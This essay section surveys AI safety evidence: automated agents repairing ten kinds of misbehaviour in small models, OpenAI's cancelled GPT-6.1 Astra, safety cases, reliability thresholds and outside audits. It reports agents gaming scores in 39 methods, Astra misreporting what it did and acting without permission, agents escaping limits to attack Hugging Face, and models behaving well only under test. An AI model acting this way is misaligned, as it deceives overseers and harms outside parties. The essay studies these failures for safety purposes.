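The most favourable evidence for repairing tendencies of this kind comes from further training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to correct ten known kinds of misbehaviour in small language models. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and the project was part of a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which develops Claude. An earlier project from the same programme, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), used an automated agent to reduce sycophancy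 and some other failures.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The agents shared what they learned, but they never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. Most of their methods used training examples that the small model had written itself.

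Chen and colleagues measured the improvement on each benchmark as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one of them fails to improve.

| Failure | Model, with billions of weights where the name gives them | Share of gap closed by the best method |
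|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection: obeying instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks: complying with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
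| Hallucination: claims that a given source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

All ten failures became less common, but sycophancy improved least. If a model had resisted a user's false belief in half the tests, closing 26% of the gap to a perfect score would raise that to 63%.

These figures are somewhat too high, because each comes from the best of roughly 150 methods and the best score usually includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore ran further tests. On a benchmark that the agents had never used, the top method beat the untreated model for all ten failures. The repairs also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In conversations generated by Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an automated auditor, the repaired models did better in almost every comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged those conversations,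 so any blind spot it has would affect both the scenarios and the scores.

The repaired models generalised better than KataGo did after adversarial training, but they faced easier tests in one respect, because nobody trained a new opponent to defeat them. Chen and colleagues also found that when they improved a model on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests, so part of the success came from using several benchmarks.

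The best automated methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures that the proposals addressed. The comparison favours the agents, because only they could revise their methods after seeing scores. Still, it suggests that developers can test many more candidate repairs than before, at about $4 an hour for each agent. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. No reported result came from a method flagged as cheating.

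### What the checks for damage could detect

Chen and colleagues checked each repaired model for drawdown with 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 instruction-following tests. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores fell entirely below the original model's interval.

Anthropic wrote in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the detailed results don't support such a strong claim. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, including drops of 9.5 to 12 points after the repairs for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. The mathematics score fell by 10 points after the repair for reward hacking. General knowledge scores stayed flat or rose in eight cases.

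Every drop in score passed the check because the tests were small. With 200 prompts, each score is uncertain by about six points, so the two intervals stop overlapping only after a drop of roughly 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that ability is unchanged. Catching a two-point drop with the same rule would take about 36 times as many prompts, or 7,200.

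All ten scores fell, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If the repairs had no effect on how well the models follow instructions, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall about once in 1,000 experiments. The ten cases are not fully independent, because they used only five models and the same 200 prompts, but even five out of five scores would fall by chance only about 3% of the time.

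Some of the jailbreak methods combined further training with a direct edit to a direction in the model's internal signals associated with refusing requests. One agent noted in the shared survey that editing a small model to change its behaviour can reduce its margin on the ability tests, and suggested more training on ordinary prompts to recover it. The instruction-following score for jailbreaks still fell by about ten points, but nobody separated the effects of editing and training.

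Repairing one failure can make another worse, so in a further trial Chen and colleagues tried to repair all ten failures together. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% in the automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, and needed only about 2,400 training examples. The scores cover only the ten failures, so they don't show that the two models were almost equally safe overall.

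The approach works only if someone has already defined and measured the failure. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so an agent working from the company's existing tests would have had no sycophancy score to improve. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether a repair survives extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters for a product like ChatGPT because each major update to GPT-4o involved new post-training.

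### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of its own tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission or tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

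OpenAI had promised in 2025 to let behavioural problems block a release, and in this case it did so before the public received the model. The tests had improved, at least for these two failures, but the remedy was still to go back to an earlier state. OpenAI did not announce a correction to the finished model. It hopes to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and develop later GPT-6 models from it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business.

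### Safety cases before training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI also proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning of their most advanced models. It would like these documents to become full safety cases, but called that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make such models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

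The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model. Developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating, isolate the model from outside systems and monitor its actions. If nobody responded to an urgent alarm, the training run would stop automatically. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, adds that a colleague outside the training team would write a report attacking the safety case. Any senior manager reviewing it could veto the run. After a serious incident, researchers would repeat parts of the training with elements removed to find the cause. OpenAI did not report doing this for GPT-4o.

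A safety case suits a training run better than a released chatbot because engineers know where the model is running, who can reach it and which outside systems it must not touch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The company depends heavily on isolation because it can't yet rely fully on a model's alignment to prevent harm. An assessor could check that isolation as ordinary engineering, much like a guard that keeps an aircraft inside its airspace. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an earlier set of limits and attacked the company Hugging Face, so the safety case needs strong evidence that the isolation will hold.

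### Existing thresholds for critical uses

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that language models and other foundation models must meet the same risk thresholds as any other system in a safety-critical or military role. They object that AI companies use the term "safety case" without following the established practice. In that practice, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate for a stated use, and the safety case must then show that the system stays below that limit. Google DeepMind's framework instead describes a safety case as setting that limit.

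Their argument is strongest where a model would replace equipment that already has to meet a threshold. An injury from a faulty system is no less serious because the system was trained rather than programmed. They argue that competition with China is a poor reason to abandon quantitative limits now, since US engineers developed such limits for nuclear power during an arms race with the Soviet Union. They also reject general benchmarks as evidence, because aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against stated requirements, never a "generic" vehicle.

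The paper gives integrity levels for functions that act only on demand, as an airbag does. Each level limits the probability of failure per demand instead of the rate of failure per hour. By the earlier calculation for brakes, showing that this probability is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure.

| Level | Highest chance of failure per demand | Trials without failure for 95% confidence | Failures a week if 500 million people each make one demand |
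|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10% | 30 | 50 million |
| SIL 2 | 1% | 300 | 5 million |
| SIL 3 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 500,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 50,000 |

The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used had about 200 questions each on average. A perfect score on one of them would show a failure rate below 1.5% only if the questions fairly represented real use, and that rate is good enough for SIL 1 but not SIL 2. Running 30,000 trials on a language model is easy, but it is hard to find 30,000 questions that represent what people will ask.

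A developer could object that such thresholds require a stated use and a named hazard, and that most conversations have neither. That is true of ChatGPT, but it doesn't justify exempting a model intended for a weapon or a power station. Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they treat a model's tendency to undermine its developers' controls as speculative. They wrote before the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents caused harm by acting outside their assigned limits. A threshold for a stated use would not have covered that harm.

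### Byrnes on the missing understanding

Byrnes, who worked at an engineering research firm from 2015 to 2021 and now works on AI safety, doubts that developers could apply such engineering to the systems they hope to build. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he describes what his former colleagues needed before they trusted a device. They needed to know what it had to do in every situation that mattered, what conditions it would face, and how each part contributed to the result. They also compared detailed predictions with tests to find anything they had overlooked. A sensor package built this way for NASA's Parker Solar Probe worked on its first trip into the sun's outer atmosphere, where nobody could have tested it beforehand.

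He is writing about AGI, meaning AI that can do whatever a very capable person can. Suppose someone asks such a system to found and run an innovative company. Nobody can specify its correct actions, because the company's value would come from ideas nobody has had yet. Developers would also be using the system in a world unlike their tests, and they could not predict its behaviour there without a deep understanding of how it works.

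Byrnes argues against specifying only what the system must not do, such as break the law, because a capable system could find loopholes in any list of prohibitions. If it reliably followed the spirit of the prohibitions, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages, but nobody knows how to build a system that reliably follows either. One reader of the essay suggested first making models 99.99% reliable at narrow tasks. Byrnes compared this with testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain.

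Readers gave better answers about today's models. One observed that companies already write long specifications for chatbots, and another that current models mostly follow them. Trial and error can also be enough when mistakes are reversible. For example, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o within a week of releasing it, though some users may have acted on its advice in the meantime. Byrnes accepts that trial and error can work if developers have unlimited low-stakes testing of the exact thing they care about. His argument is strongest for agents that can cause irreversible damage. He considers the practices of high-reliability engineering the bare minimum for AGI, but says that nobody knows how to carry them out.

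Another reader proposed running many copies of a model so that well-behaved ones could restrain the others. That would help with occasional random misbehaviour, but copies with the same weights can share a systematic failure.

### Adapting the safety case

Supporters of safety cases for advanced AI do not claim the understanding that Byrnes asks for. In its sketches of such cases, Anthropic says that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. It asks instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts a limit on the probability of catastrophe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), from the University of York, draws on the long use of safety cases in other industries to rethink how developers should construct them for frontier AI.

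The best reason for adapting the method is that assessors have always used it with imperfect evidence. They approve brake software without proof of its failure rate, and a written argument at least lets them see which claim each test supports. If a written argument for the GPT-4o update had included the claim that "the update does not make the model more sycophantic", assessors would have seen that no test supported it and that the testers' unease counted against it.

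Khlaaf and Myers West would answer that a well-organised argument still needs a limit to meet. OpenAI has since proposed one kind of limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability. The level would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values from different laboratories are hard to compare. Perplexity also measures ability rather than how often a model causes harm, so it could determine when a company must present a safety case but not whether the case is good enough.

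A case can also omit the hazard that matters. thezvi welcomes OpenAI's guidelines but worries about relying on a list of known risks. He wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's preparedness framework before leaving the company, thinks rules are not enough without a slower, more careful culture. He wants laboratories to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*.

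Outside assessors have begun to examine some of the claims. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test, so the claim about tests is weak without the other three.

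Apollo will publish its methods and conclusions. OpenAI may remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.
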